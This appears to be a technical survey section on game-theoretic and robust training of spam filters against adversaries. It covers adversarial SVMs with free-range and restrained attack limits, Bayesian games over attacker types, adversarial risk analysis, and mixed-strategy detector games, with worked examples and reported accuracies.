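In the 2011 tests, the differences in training time grew with the sample size, although the Stackelberg filter with a linear sender trained much faster than the other game models. The line search for Nash filters was up to 150 times slower than ordinary training. Brückner noted that providers train their filters on millions of emails with hundreds of thousands of features, and that some of the methods could not be applied directly at that scale.

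## Support vector machines trained against two models of attack, from 2012

The filters of Brückner and his co-authors depend on $\rho_G$, the strength of the sender's penalty for changing messages, which is hard to estimate from old mail. In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) replaced the penalty with a limit on how far an attacker can move each message. They assumed the attacker does as much damage as the limit allows, and trained a support vector machine for that case. Their training problem is convex, unlike the Stackelberg game of 2011, so a standard solver can find the best filter.

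The score is now $w^\top x_i+b$, where the constant $b$ shifts the threshold. The hinge loss is again the amount, if any, by which the margin $y_i(w^\top x_i+b)$ falls short of 1.

### Two limits on movement

The attacker adds a displacement $\delta_i$ to each spam message and leaves legitimate mail alone. In the free-range attack, the attacker only needs to know the smallest and largest value that each feature can take:

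$$C_f\,(x_j^{\min}-x_{ij})\ \le\ \delta_{ij}\ \le\ C_f\,(x_j^{\max}-x_{ij})$$

The constant $C_f$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the distance to either bound that a feature can move. At 0 nothing moves, and at 1 the message can go anywhere within the bounds. Zhou and colleagues suggest cutting off extreme values, for example by using the 1% and 99% quantiles as the bounds.

A free-range spammer may destroy the advertisement while disguising it. In the restrained attack, the spammer instead picks a legitimate target $x_i^t$ and can only move each feature towards it:

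$$0\ \le\ (x^t_{ij}-x_{ij})\,\delta_{ij}\ \le\ C_\xi\Big(1-C_\delta\,\frac{|x^t_{ij}-x_{ij}|}{|x_{ij}|+|x^t_{ij}|}\Big)(x^t_{ij}-x_{ij})^2$$

Dividing by the squared distance shows that a feature can move at most a fraction $p_{ij}=C_\xi(1-C_\delta\,|x^t_{ij}-x_{ij}|/(|x_{ij}|+|x^t_{ij}|))$ of the way to its target, where both constants lie between 0 and 1. A larger $C_\xi$ allows more movement for every feature. A larger $C_\delta$ allows less, especially for features that are far from the target relative to their size, because larger changes reduce the message's value to the spammer more. The target can be a rough guess, such as the average of some legitimate messages.

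### One message under both attacks

Suppose a spam message contains a sales word 8 times and an everyday word twice, and both counts can range from 0 to 10. The filter gives the words weights of 0.5 and −0.5, with $b=0$, so the score is 3. The target contains the sales word twice and the everyday word 6 times.

With $C_f=0.3$, the free-range attacker can lower the first count by $0.3\times8=2.4$ and raise the second by the same amount. The restrained attacker with $C_\delta=C_\xi=1$ can move the first count $1-6/10=40\%$ of the way to the target, which is again 2.4. The second count can go $1-4/8=50\%$ of the way, which is 2. (The model allows fractional counts.)

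| Attack | Message after the attack | Score | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (8, 2) | 3.0 | 0 |
| Free-range, $C_f=0.3$ | (5.6, 4.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Free-range, $C_f=1$ | (0, 10) | −5.0 | 6.0 |
| Restrained, $C_\delta=1$, $C_\xi=0.5$ | (6.8, 3) | 1.9 | 0 |
| Restrained, $C_\delta=1$, $C_\xi=1$ | (5.6, 4) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Restrained, $C_\delta=0.5$, $C_\xi=1$ | (3.8, 5) | −0.6 | 1.6 |

The target has a score of −2. The strongest free-range attack therefore produces a message that looks more legitimate than legitimate mail and no longer mentions the product.

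The restrained limit can prevent the attacker from changing a feature whose value is zero. If the everyday word were missing from the spam message, the fraction in the formula would be $6/6=1$, and with $C_\delta=1$ the attacker could not add the word. This rules out the added-word attack of Dalvi and colleagues. The fraction is also 1 when a feature and its target have opposite signs, so with $C_\delta=1$ the attacker could not change that feature either.

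### One convex program

The learner has to minimise its loss over $w$ while the attacker maximises it over $\delta$. Let $s_i$ be the largest amount by which the attacker can lower the score of spam message $i$. The worst-case loss on that message is then $\max(0,\,1-(w^\top x_i+b)+s_i)$. As in the feature-deletion model of Globerson and Roweis, linear programming duality turns the attacker's maximum into a minimum. For the free-range attack,

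$$s_i=\max_{\delta_i}\,(-w^\top\delta_i)=\min_{u_i,v_i\ge0}\;C_f\sum_j\big[u_{ij}(x_{ij}-x_j^{\min})+v_{ij}(x_j^{\max}-x_{ij})\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_i-v_i=w.$$

Any permitted $u_i$ and $v_i$ give a total at least as large as the possible damage, and the best choice makes the two equal. The best choice puts positive weights in $u_i$, since the attacker exploits them by lowering the feature, and the absolute values of negative weights in $v_i$. In the example with $C_f=0.3$, the total is $0.3\,(0.5\times8+0.5\times8)=2.4$, which is the drop in score from 3 to 0.6.

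Both players' problems are now minimisations, so the learner can solve them together:

$$\min_{w,b,\xi,t,u,v}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \xi_i\ge0,\quad \xi_i\ge1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)+t_i,$$

where $C$ sets the importance of the losses relative to the penalty. For spam, $t_i$ must be at least the sum in the dual problem, whose constraints on $u_i$ and $v_i$ also apply. For legitimate mail, $t_i$ is zero. The objective is quadratic and every constraint is linear, so this is a convex quadratic program. The restrained attack leads to a program of the same kind, with

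$$s_i=\sum_j p_{ij}\,\max\big(0,\;w_j(x_{ij}-x^t_{ij})\big).$$

A feature adds to this sum only if moving it towards the target lowers the score.

In the free-range model, $s_i$ is the sum of the absolute weights, each multiplied by how far the attacker can move that feature. Training therefore makes the filter rely more on features the attacker can move only a little. Spreading weight over many features protects a filter against a few deletions, but it does not help against an attacker who can move all the features at once.

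This is worst-case training, because the attacker's only goal is to increase the learner's loss. Kantarcioglu and Xi explain in *Adversarial Data Mining* that they limit the attacker's capabilities instead of modelling its utility directly. The attacker can alter a message without penalty up to a fixed limit but no further, so it never has to weigh a better disguise against a less effective advertisement.

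The resulting filter is a Stackelberg solution only for this zero-sum game. With the hinge loss and these limits, it also solves the simultaneous-move version. It is generally not an equilibrium of either kind once the spammer has its own costs, as in the games of Brückner and his co-authors. *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2019) accordingly lists the method among zero-sum games.

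### Tests on spam and web spam

Zhou and colleagues simulated attacks by moving every malicious test example towards a randomly chosen legitimate one. At a strength of 0.5, each feature moves half the distance. At full strength, each malicious example becomes a copy of a legitimate one and no filter can distinguish the two, so the tables below omit that case.

The first collection was SpamBase, where 39.4% of the emails are spam. Zhou and colleagues set aside half of it for testing, trained each filter on a tenth of the other half (about 230 emails), and repeated this ten times. The restrained filters used the average legitimate message as the target, with $C_\xi=1$. The entries are accuracies in percent.

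| Filter | No attack | Strength 0.3 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 88.1 | 80.9 | 74.2 | 68.0 |
| Free-range, $C_f=0.1$ | 88.2 | 85.2 | 81.7 | 75.7 |
| Free-range, $C_f=0.5$ | 87.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 | 80.4 |
| Free-range, $C_f=0.9$ | 82.4 | 82.9 | 81.5 | 80.2 |
| Restrained, $C_\delta=0.9$ | 87.4 | 82.1 | 76.6 | 72.0 |
| Restrained, $C_\delta=0.5$ | 87.4 | 86.0 | 84.9 | 80.4 |
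| Restrained, $C_\delta=0.1$ | 83.6 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 81.5 |

On this collection, moderate settings of either model lose about one point when there is no attack and gain about 12 under a strong one. The two models perform almost equally well.

The second collection, web spam, contains 350,000 pages, each described by 254 features that count how often each byte occurs. The filters trained on 3,500 pages. Here the restrained filters used $C_\delta=1$ and varied $C_\xi$.

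| Filter | No attack | Strength 0.3 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 87.4 | 76.9 | 64.4 | 53.4 |
| Free-range, $C_f=0.1$ | 81.4 | 79.0 | 72.7 | 59.1 |
| Free-range, $C_f=0.3$ | 76.0 | 74.6 | 73.2 | 64.3 |
| Free-range, $C_f=0.7$ | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Restrained, $C_\xi=0.1$ | 87.3 | 82.2 | 69.9 | 55.2 |
| Restrained, $C_\xi=0.5$ | 85.5 | 83.3 | 77.2 | 64.1 |
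| Restrained, $C_\xi=0.9$ | 82.2 | 80.3 | 74.9 | 67.1 |

(In both tables, the ordinary machine's results come from the free-range experiments. Its results in the restrained experiments differ by about two points at most.)

With $C_f=0.7$, the accuracy is the same at every attack strength, evidently because the filter labels every page as spam. The filter is trained against spam that could look like almost anything, so blocking everything is the safest choice. The same thing happened on artificial data with two well-separated classes, where the ordinary machine was 100% accurate without an attack and a free-range machine with $C_f=0.9$ was 50% accurate.

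Zhou and colleagues write that the restrained model loses no accuracy on web spam when there is no attack. Their figures support this only for mild settings. At $C_\xi=0.5$, the restrained model is 1.6 points less accurate than the ordinary machine in the same runs without an attack, and 11.3 points more accurate at attack strength 0.5. If every test were one of these two cases, the restrained model would be more accurate on average once attacks made up more than about 12% of tests. For the free-range model with $C_f=0.3$, that threshold is 56%.

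Accuracy, like the F-measure, gives equal weight to blocked legitimate mail and missed spam. On SpamBase, the restrained filter with $C_\delta=0.1$ loses 4.8 points of accuracy when there is no attack. If it misses no more spam than the ordinary machine, it must block at least another 8% of legitimate mail. Zhou and colleagues left cost-sensitive measures to future work.

The test attack was designed to match neither training model, to avoid biasing the results. But a restrained filter trains against spam moving towards the average legitimate message, and the test spam moves towards random legitimate messages, which is the same direction on average. The simulated attacker also ignores the filter. It blends spam with legitimate mail without searching for the changes that would most lower a particular filter's score. The only other comparison was with a one-class support vector machine, which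 learns the outline of a single class and did worse than the ordinary machine on both collections at every attack strength. The tests include neither the deletion method of Globerson and Roweis nor the filters of Brückner and Scheffer.

The restrained model did not help in every test. On artificial data with overlapping classes, it stayed within one percentage point of the ordinary machine at every setting of $C_\xi$. These runs used $C_\delta=1$ and features with values on both sides of zero, so the limit probably kept many features from moving at all, which would make the training nearly the same as ordinary training.

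Zhou and colleagues recommend $C_f\le0.3$, $C_\delta\le0.5$ or $C_\xi\ge0.5$. They suggest starting with a value that works against attacks proposed by experts in the field, then assuming stronger attacks until performance begins to fall. The constants can also differ between features, so that a feature the attacker cannot change stays fixed. The learner still needs a good guess of how far spam will move.

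### Curved boundaries and faster training

Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, extended worst-case training to kernel machines, which can draw curved boundaries between the classes. A kernel machine maps each example to a point $\phi(x)$ in a larger space and separates the classes there. If the attacker can move an example by a distance of at most $\epsilon$, the possible positions form a ball in the original space but an irregular region after the mapping. Wu and colleagues enclosed that region in a new ball. For a kernel $f(\|x-x'\|)$ that decreases with distance, the new ball has radius $\epsilon'=\sqrt{2f(0)-2f(\epsilon)}$, and the worst-case loss becomes

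$$\max\big(0,\;1-y_i(w^\top\phi(x_i)+b)+\epsilon'\|w\|\big).$$

They also tested the free-range machine with $C_f=0.1$ on images instead of spam. It distinguished cars from trucks with 73.7% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 75.7% for an ordinary kernel machine and 75.2% for the better version of their own method. They then ran four standard attacks on this task and on a second one, telling the handwritten digits 0 and 4 apart. Their own method beat the ordinary kernel machine in all eight of these tests, while the free-range machine beat it in only three.

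This is weak evidence against free-range training. The free-range machine was linear, and Wu and colleagues did not include an ordinary linear machine, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of a straight boundary. The attacks were also of a different kind, since standard image attacks alter both classes and exploit knowledge of the model or its outputs.

The free-range machine took about ten hours on the car and truck images, compared with about 20 minutes for the kernel methods. Some of that time may be avoidable, because Zhou and colleagues' program has a separate $u_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$ for every message and feature. The best values are the same for all spam messages, so one pair per feature would be enough.

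In *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines*, Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2026) found another way to speed up training for linear machines with a limit on the total distance moved. During training, their algorithm calculates how far the current weights can be from the best ones. It drops any message whose worst-case margin would stay above 1 for all weights within that distance, because that message cannot affect the final filter. This made training on SpamBase 1.5 to 9.9 times faster without changing the solution.

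The new ball of Wu and colleagues also contains points that correspond to no real example, so their filter guards against some impossible attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) say that this approach is often over-conservative and that adversarial training of kernel machines is an open problem. For an attacker who can change every feature by up to $\epsilon$, they estimate the damage from the slope of the score $f$ at each training example and add $\epsilon\sum_j|\partial f/\partial x_j|$ to the loss. The estimate is reliable only for small changes. Training with this added term is a convex problem for two classes and the logistic loss, and it made their kernel classifiers more robust on images.

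For a linear filter, the added term is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses adversarial training using a robust support vector machine that contains the same sum. In that machine, every feature can move equally far in both directions, whereas in the free-range model only spam moves, and how far it can move depends on the message.

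Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham, three of the original researchers, also tried to cover a wider range of attacks by combining several classifiers. *Sparse Bayesian Adversarial Learning Using Relevance Vector Machine Ensembles* (2012) uses relevance vector machines, a Bayesian relative of support vector machines, and represents possible attacks by varying the kernel parameters during training. Zhou and Kantarcioglu later built nested games in which the learner faces several types of attacker, some mild and some aggressive, and does not know which it will meet.

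## Games with an attacker of unknown type, from 2013

In a game of complete information, each player knows the other's cost function. Scheffer, in *Transfer Learning Adversarial Learning*, contrasts this with incomplete information, where at least one player is uncertain about the other's costs and must average over its beliefs about them. Email providers have incomplete information. Brückner and colleagues could learn almost nothing about the sender's penalty $\rho_G$ from old mail, so any single value the learner puts into the game is a guess. From 2013, several groups replaced the single guess with a range of possible attackers, each with a probability.

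### Types and priors

A player's type is the private information that determines its costs. The learner doesn't know the attacker's type, but has a prior, a probability distribution over the types it might face.

Take the one-point regression example from the Stackelberg game, where the feature starts at 1, the learner wants the prediction $w\dot x$ to be 1 and the data generator wants it to be 0. Now give the data generator's interest in the prediction a weight $c$:

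$$\theta_L=(w\dot x-1)^2+0.25\,w^2,\qquad \theta_G=c\,(w\dot x)^2+(\dot x-1)^2.$$

Suppose four out of five spammers are easy to deter, with weight $c=0.25$, and one in five is hard to deter, with $c=4$. The average weight is 1, the value in the original example. A type with weight $c$ responds to a filter $w$ by choosing $\dot x=1/(1+cw^2)$.

In a Bayesian equilibrium, each attacker type minimises its own cost given the filter, and the learner minimises its expected cost over the types. Here the learner chooses $w=0.87$. The first type lowers the feature to 0.84 and the second to 0.25. If the prior put all its probability on one type, this would be an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

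The learner cannot replace the two types with the average spammer. That spammer, with $c=1$, would lead to a Nash weight of 1.00 and a feature of 0.50. Against the same weight, the two actual types choose 0.80 and 0.20, for a probability-weighted average of 0.68. This differs from 0.50 because the feature does not fall linearly in $c$.

### The Bayesian regression game

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, introduced this kind of game to adversarial learning. Brückner and Scheffer were among the co-authors. The learner fits a linear regression, and the data generator wants the prediction for message $i$ to be some target $z_i$ instead of the true value $y_i$. With squared losses and penalties, the costs are

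$$\theta_L=\sum_i c_{L,i}(w^\top\dot x_i-y_i)^2+\|w\|^2,\qquad \theta_G=\sum_i c_{G,i}(w^\top\dot x_i-z_i)^2+\sum_i\|\dot x_i-x_i\|^2.$$

The learner is uncertain only about the data generator's weights $c_{G,i}$. It still knows the data generator's goal and how changes to the data are penalized, but not how much the data generator cares about each message. A large weight has the same effect as a small penalty on transformations, so a prior over the weights also covers uncertainty about $\rho_G$.

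The data generator's best response has a closed form:

$$\dot x_i=x_i-\frac{c_{G,i}\,(w^\top x_i-z_i)}{1+c_{G,i}\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

This moves the prediction a fraction $c_{G,i}\|w\|^2/(1+c_{G,i}\|w\|^2)$ of the way from its old value to the target. With $\|w\|^2=1$, a weight $c_{G,i}$ of 0.25 moves it 20% of the way and a weight of 4 moves it 80%.

Squared losses also make it easy to see what the uncertainty does to the learner. Let $m_i$ be the mean of the changed message under the prior and $\Sigma_i$ its covariance. The expected loss on the message is then

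$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top\dot x_i-y_i)^2\big]=(w^\top m_i-y_i)^2+w^\top\Sigma_i\,w.$$

The second term is an additional penalty on the learner's weights, and it is largest for features whose future values depend most on the attacker's type. In the one-point example, the feature's variance at equilibrium is 0.056, so the learner's effective penalty is $0.306w^2$ instead of $0.25w^2$. If the learner knew the attacker's weights, this term would be absent.

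### When the equilibrium is unique

Großhans and colleagues proved conditions under which the game has exactly one Bayesian equilibrium. Their theorem covers only squared losses. The 2012 theorem on Nash games requires the two players' losses to have the same second derivative. Squared losses do not need to meet this requirement exactly, because their second derivatives differ at most by a constant factor, which the proof technique can handle.

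The case of one message and one feature shows how uncertainty affects the condition. Each type counts as a separate player, so the argument from the Nash game can rescale each type's gradient by its own constant. If the learner's penalty is $\rho w^2$ and $s_c$ is the prediction after type $c$ has acted, the equilibrium is unique when

$$4\rho\;>\;c_L\,\mathbb{E}\big[c\,(2s_c-y-z)^2\big]$$

for all allowed actions. In the example, $4\rho$ is 1 and the average of $c$ is also 1, so the condition holds as long as all predictions stay strictly between 0 and 1. Against a known spammer with $c=4$, the same guarantee would need a penalty four times as large. An aggressive type that is rare counts only in proportion to its probability, so uncertainty can make uniqueness easier to guarantee than complete information about a bad opponent would.

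Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021) extended the result to other convex, smooth costs in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*. The data generator's strategy in a Bayesian game is a function that assigns a changed sample to every possible set of weights, so the players' combined action has infinitely many dimensions. Guo and colleagues stacked the two players' gradients as in Rosen's criterion, took the expectation over types, and showed that strict monotonicity again gives a single equilibrium if the action sets are compact. This condition applies to the game as a whole, so a learner with logistic losses, for example, still has to check that its losses and penalties satisfy it.

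With finitely many types, the problem is finite-dimensional but large. For $K$ types, $n$ messages and $m$ features, it has $m+mnK$ unknowns, or 285,057 for ten types, 500 messages and the 57 features of SpamBase. Guo and colleagues proposed an algorithm that draws one type from the prior in each round and updates only that type's data and the learner's weights, so the computation per round doesn't depend on the number of types. Under a stronger form of monotonicity, the expected squared distance to the equilibrium after $t$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

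### Computing and testing the equilibrium

Großhans and colleagues used a fixed-point method that computes the data generator's responses to the current weights, averages over the prior, refits the regression and repeats. In the one-point example, refitting means setting $w=\mathbb{E}[\dot x]/(\mathbb{E}[\dot x^2]+0.25)$. Starting from the ordinary weight of 0.80, the method gives 0.867 and then 0.872, close to the equilibrium value of 0.873. For realistic priors, the averages usually have no closed form and must be approximated. The method is also not guaranteed to converge.

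For squared losses, Guo and colleagues replaced it with a single minimisation. They substituted the data generator's best response $\dot x_i(w,c)$ into the learner's expected cost:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_c\Big[\sum_i c_{L,i}\big(w^\top\dot x_i(w,c)-y_i\big)^2\Big]+\|w\|^2.$$

They describe the solution as the Bayesian equilibrium, but it is generally a different point. Because the data change with $w$ in this formula, it describes the problem of a Stackelberg leader who is unsure of the follower's type. In the one-point example, the two solutions are clearly different:

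| Method | Weight $w$ | Learner's cost, $c=0.25$ | Learner's cost, $c=4$ | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.357 |
| Nash equilibrium for $c=1$ | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.410 |
| Bayesian equilibrium | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.370 |
| Guo and colleagues' minimisation | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.352 |

These are the costs after each type has responded to the weight in that row. Most of the difference between the methods comes from the aggressive type, although its prior probability is only one fifth.

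Großhans and colleagues compared their Bayesian strategy with the Nash strategy, worst-case training and ordinary linear regression. Guo and colleagues adapted the design for SpamBase but left out worst-case training. They drew 500 emails for training and 500 for testing, transformed the test emails with a data generator whose weights were drawn from the prior, and measured the root mean squared error of the predictions. They repeated this for ten random splits and three families of priors (Gaussian, gamma and lognormal). They computed the Nash strategy as if the weights equalled the mean of the prior.

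The Nash strategy and ordinary ridge regression had fairly low errors when the prior's variance was small, and did badly when it was large. One would expect this from the extra penalty term in the expected loss. Guo and colleagues' minimisation had lower errors than both and also beat the fixed-point method. Some of this advantage may come from solving the leader's problem instead of looking for the equilibrium.

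The test shows little about how the learner would do with a wrong prior, because the learner always knew the distribution that the data generator's weights were drawn from. The Gaussian prior is also a strange model of a spammer. With a mean and standard deviation of 1, it makes about 16% of the weights negative, and a data generator with a negative weight wants to miss its own target.

### One leader and several types of follower

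In Zhou and Kantarcioglu's nested games of 2016, the learner also faces several types of attacker, but it commits to a mixture of classifiers. At the inner level, the learner plays a separate, ordinary Stackelberg game against each type, which produces one classifier per type. At the outer level, it chooses the probability of using each classifier. Each type of attacker knows the probabilities, but not which classifier it will face, and responds with its best attack.

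Write $\pi_k$ for the prior probability of type $k$, $p_m$ for the probability of using classifier $m$, and $R_m(a)$ for the learner's payoff when classifier $m$ meets attack $a$. The outer problem is

$$\max_p\ \sum_k\pi_k\sum_m p_m R_m(a_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_k\in\arg\max_a\sum_m p_m F_m^k(a),$$

where $F_m^k(a)$ is the payoff of type $k$. This is a Bayesian Stackelberg game with a finite list of actions. Paruchuri and co-authors had published an exact algorithm for such games in 2008, for use in security problems.

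A made-up example shows why mixing can help. One classifier is 90% accurate under a mild attack and 60% accurate under a strong one. A more robust classifier is 80% accurate under both. Four in five attackers are opportunists, who use the strong attack only if it lowers expected accuracy by more than 12 points. The rest always use it.

If the learner always uses the first classifier, every attacker uses the strong attack and accuracy is 60%. The cautious classifier guarantees 80%. If the learner uses the first classifier 40% of the time, the strong attack lowers expected accuracy by $0.4\times30=12$ points, so it is no longer worthwhile for the opportunists. The learner's accuracy is then 84% against opportunists and 72% against the others, an average of 81.6%. (This assumes that opportunists choose the mild attack when they are indifferent. A probability just under 40% makes the assumption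 unnecessary.)

The gain comes entirely from the change in the opportunists' behaviour. If each type's attack were the same whatever the learner did, a mixture's average accuracy would be a weighted average of its classifiers' accuracies, so some single classifier would do at least as well as any mixture.

Zhou and Kantarcioglu reported that the nested game gave a more reliable defense against several types of attacker, on artificial and real data. The learner still has to specify the attacker types and their probabilities, and defending against an attacker of another type may require a classifier that the inner games never produced.

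### Simulating the attacker's decision

Adversarial risk analysis is used to choose one side's action without solving for an equilibrium. The defender treats the attacker's action as uncertain, estimates its probability by modelling the attacker's decision, and maximises the defender's own expected utility. David Ríos Insua and two co-authors proposed the approach in 2009, and *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) cites applications to counterterrorism, cybersecurity and Somali piracy.

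Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, applied it to spam. They started from the model of Dalvi and colleagues, in which a filter sums over all the original messages that a spammer might have turned into the one that arrived. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that they knew the spammer's prices and gains, so each original either became the received message $\dot x$ or did not. Naveiro and colleagues gave each possibility a probability. Their filter blocks $\dot x$ if

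$$\sum_x P(x\to\dot x)\,P(x\mid\text{spam})\;>\;t\,P(\dot x\mid\text{legitimate}),$$

where $t$ depends on the share of spam and the penalties for the two kinds of mistake.

Suppose $t=1$ and a message containing the word "meeting" has probability 0.004 among legitimate mail and 0.0005 among unaltered spam. The same message without "meeting" has probability 0.010 among spam. An ordinary filter compares 0.0005 with 0.004 and delivers the message. If the spammer has a 60% probability of adding the word, disguised spam alone contributes 0.006, and the new filter blocks the message. At 30%, the total is at most 0.0035, and the new filter delivers it.

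Naveiro and colleagues estimated these probabilities by simulating the spammer's decision 1,000 times. Each simulation draws random values for the spammer's gain when spam gets through, loss when the filter blocks it, penalty for each added word, tolerance for risk, and estimate of the chance of being blocked. It then finds the attack that maximizes expected utility for those values. The estimate of $P(x\to\dot x)$ is the share of simulations in which the spammer turns $x$ into $\dot x$.

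The spammer's estimate of the chance of being blocked is the hardest of these to model. It depends on what the spammer thinks the filter will do, which depends on what the spammer thinks the defender expects the spammer to do, and so on indefinitely. Naveiro and colleagues stop this regress by centring the spammer's estimate on the defender's own probability that the altered message is spam, with an adjustable spread. More generally, they recommend modelling each level of this reasoning until no information is left, then putting a non-informative prior, one meant to favour no value, on whatever remains.

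They compared the method with naive Bayes on mail to which a simulated spammer had added one or two words. The entries are percentages averaged over 100 random splits.

| Attack and collection | Accuracy, naive Bayes | Accuracy, new filter | Spam missed, naive Bayes | Spam missed, new filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, SpamBase | 76.1 | 91.9 | 50.0 | 17.7 |
| Two words, SpamBase | 72.4 | 90.4 | 60.1 | 18.7 |
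| Two words, Enron-Spam | 53.4 | 82.4 | 100 | 30.5 |
| Two words, Ling-Spam | 80.0 | 95.8 | 100 | 5.7 |

In the one-word test, the new filter blocked 1.9% of legitimate mail. The paper gives 68% for naive Bayes, but this must be a misprint for 6.8%, because blocking 68% of legitimate mail would by itself push accuracy below 60%.

Naive Bayes was 88.6% accurate on unaltered mail, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020), and the new filter was even more accurate on attacked mail. As in the experiments of Dalvi and colleagues, much of this gain arises because the penalty for adding a word is so small that the simulated spammer almost never sends a message unchanged. The comparisons on attacked mail do not test the filter against a spammer who keeps using the old template.

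The uncertainty in these tests was also small. The simulated spammer's true gain was 5, and the defender's prior for it had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The prior for the price of a word was also centred on the true value.

Naveiro and colleagues ran one test with a wrong model, in which the spammer's estimate of the chance of being blocked differed from what the defender assumed. They compared their filter with a version that treated the assumed value as certain. The two performed about equally when the assumption was nearly right, and their filter did better when the assumption was far off. Their filter's accuracy never fell below 87%. But too wide a prior reduced accuracy when the spammer behaved as assumed, so widening the prior is not always safer for the defender.

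Unlike most methods in this field, which do their heavy computation in training, this one does it for every incoming message, because it runs a separate simulation for each possible original. If the spammer can add up to $k$ words from a vocabulary of $n$, the number of originals grows roughly as $n^k$. Sampling half of them halved the typical running time and lowered accuracy in the one-word test from 91.9% to 90.5%. With a tenth, accuracy fell to 84.1%.

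### Common knowledge and the source of the prior

Rios Insua and colleagues object that equilibrium concepts assume common knowledge, meaning that each player knows the other's cost function and knows that the other knows its own. In security, the players have good reason to hide this information. Scheffer, who helped develop the Nash models, also calls these models "probably not quite realistic for most applications", though perhaps more realistic than training for the worst case or for no attack.

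A Bayesian game only partly answers this objection. The learner no longer needs to know the spammer's type, but at equilibrium each type responds to the learner's weights, which depend on the learner's prior. A spammer who can't see the filter would therefore have to know what the learner believes about spammers. Adversarial risk analysis removes this requirement, because the learner needs only its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what the spammer thinks.

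The objection is much weaker when the spammer can study the filter before acting. The spammer then doesn't need to know the provider's prior, and a provider that commits to a filter after averaging over types relies only on its own beliefs and on the spammer responding sensibly. Rios Insua and colleagues themselves acknowledge that an attacker who moves second has time to learn about the system, although they consider perfect knowledge unrealistic.

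The more serious difficulty for both approaches is where the beliefs come from. A non-informative prior does not solve this, because the result depends on which quantity the prior describes. If the spammer's weight $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 4, its average is 2.1. If the relative cost of changing a message, $1/c$, is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the average weight is only 0.74. Both priors are meant to express no knowledge beyond the range, but they describe spammers of very different strength. In defence of priors, a learner who picks a single value for the spammer's costs has also chosen a prior, one that gives every other value zero probability.

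Naveiro and colleagues suggest that a defender who plays repeatedly could update its beliefs about the attacker's utilities, but they left this to future work. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) showed that a few parameters are enough to describe the equilibrium classifiers in their game, so the defender can adjust those parameters after each round of feedback. The defender's regret, the amount by which it does worse than the best fixed choice in hindsight, stays small however many messages are possible.

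This kind of learning needs reliable feedback about past decisions, and a provider often never finds out whether a message it blocked was legitimate. An attacker that expects the provider to learn may also hold back at first, so that it looks like a type that is easy to deter.

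## Randomised strategies for both players, from 2016

In Zhou and Kantarcioglu's nested games, the learner chose a classifier at random, but each attacker picked a single attack. Real attackers also use randomness, as when spammers pad messages with random dictionary text or malware authors hide known code among random strings. In 2016, two groups of researchers modelled games in which both players randomise.

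### Two detectors and two kinds of spam

A pure strategy is a single action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, from which the player draws one each time.

Suppose a provider can run only one of two detectors on each message, and a spammer can send an advertisement as text or as an image. The spammer gains 10 from each delivered text message and 5 from each delivered image. Each entry gives the share of spam caught and the spammer's average gain per message.

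| Detector | Text spam | Image spam |
|---|---|---|
| Text detector | 90%, gain 1 | 20%, gain 4 |
| Image detector | 30%, gain 7 | 80%, gain 1 |

This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If the provider always runs the text detector, the spammer sends images. The provider then does better with the image detector, the spammer goes back to text, and the cycle starts again.

In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities leave the other with nothing to gain by switching. Let $p$ be the probability of running the text detector and $q$ the probability of sending text. Then

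$$p+7(1-p)=4p+(1-p),\qquad 0.9q+0.2(1-q)=0.3q+0.8(1-q),$$

which gives $p=\tfrac23$ and $q=\tfrac12$. The provider catches 55% of the spam.

The provider's equilibrium probabilities depend on the spammer's gains, but knowing those gains does not help the provider here. If it ignored them and prepared for the worst case, it would run the text detector with probability $\tfrac5{12}$ and catch 55% of either kind of spam. The equilibrium mix would catch only 40% if the spammer sent nothing but images.

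The knowledge becomes useful if the provider can commit to its probabilities and the spammer learns them. With $p=0.65$, text is slightly more profitable than images, so the spammer sends text and the provider catches 69% of it. A provider that announced a single detector could catch at most 30%.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one mixed equilibrium. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) applies this theorem to the choice of sensors in a network. The theorem does not cover games with infinitely many actions, such as attacks that alter an image by any small amount. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that these games have no equilibrium if both players are deterministic. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mixed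 Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that approximate equilibria always exist if both players randomise.

### Which classifiers to mix

With $n$ possible attacks there are $2^n$ classifiers, since each one flags some subset of the attacks. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, showed that the defender needs only $n+1$ of them. For 20 attacks, that means 21 classifiers instead of about a million.

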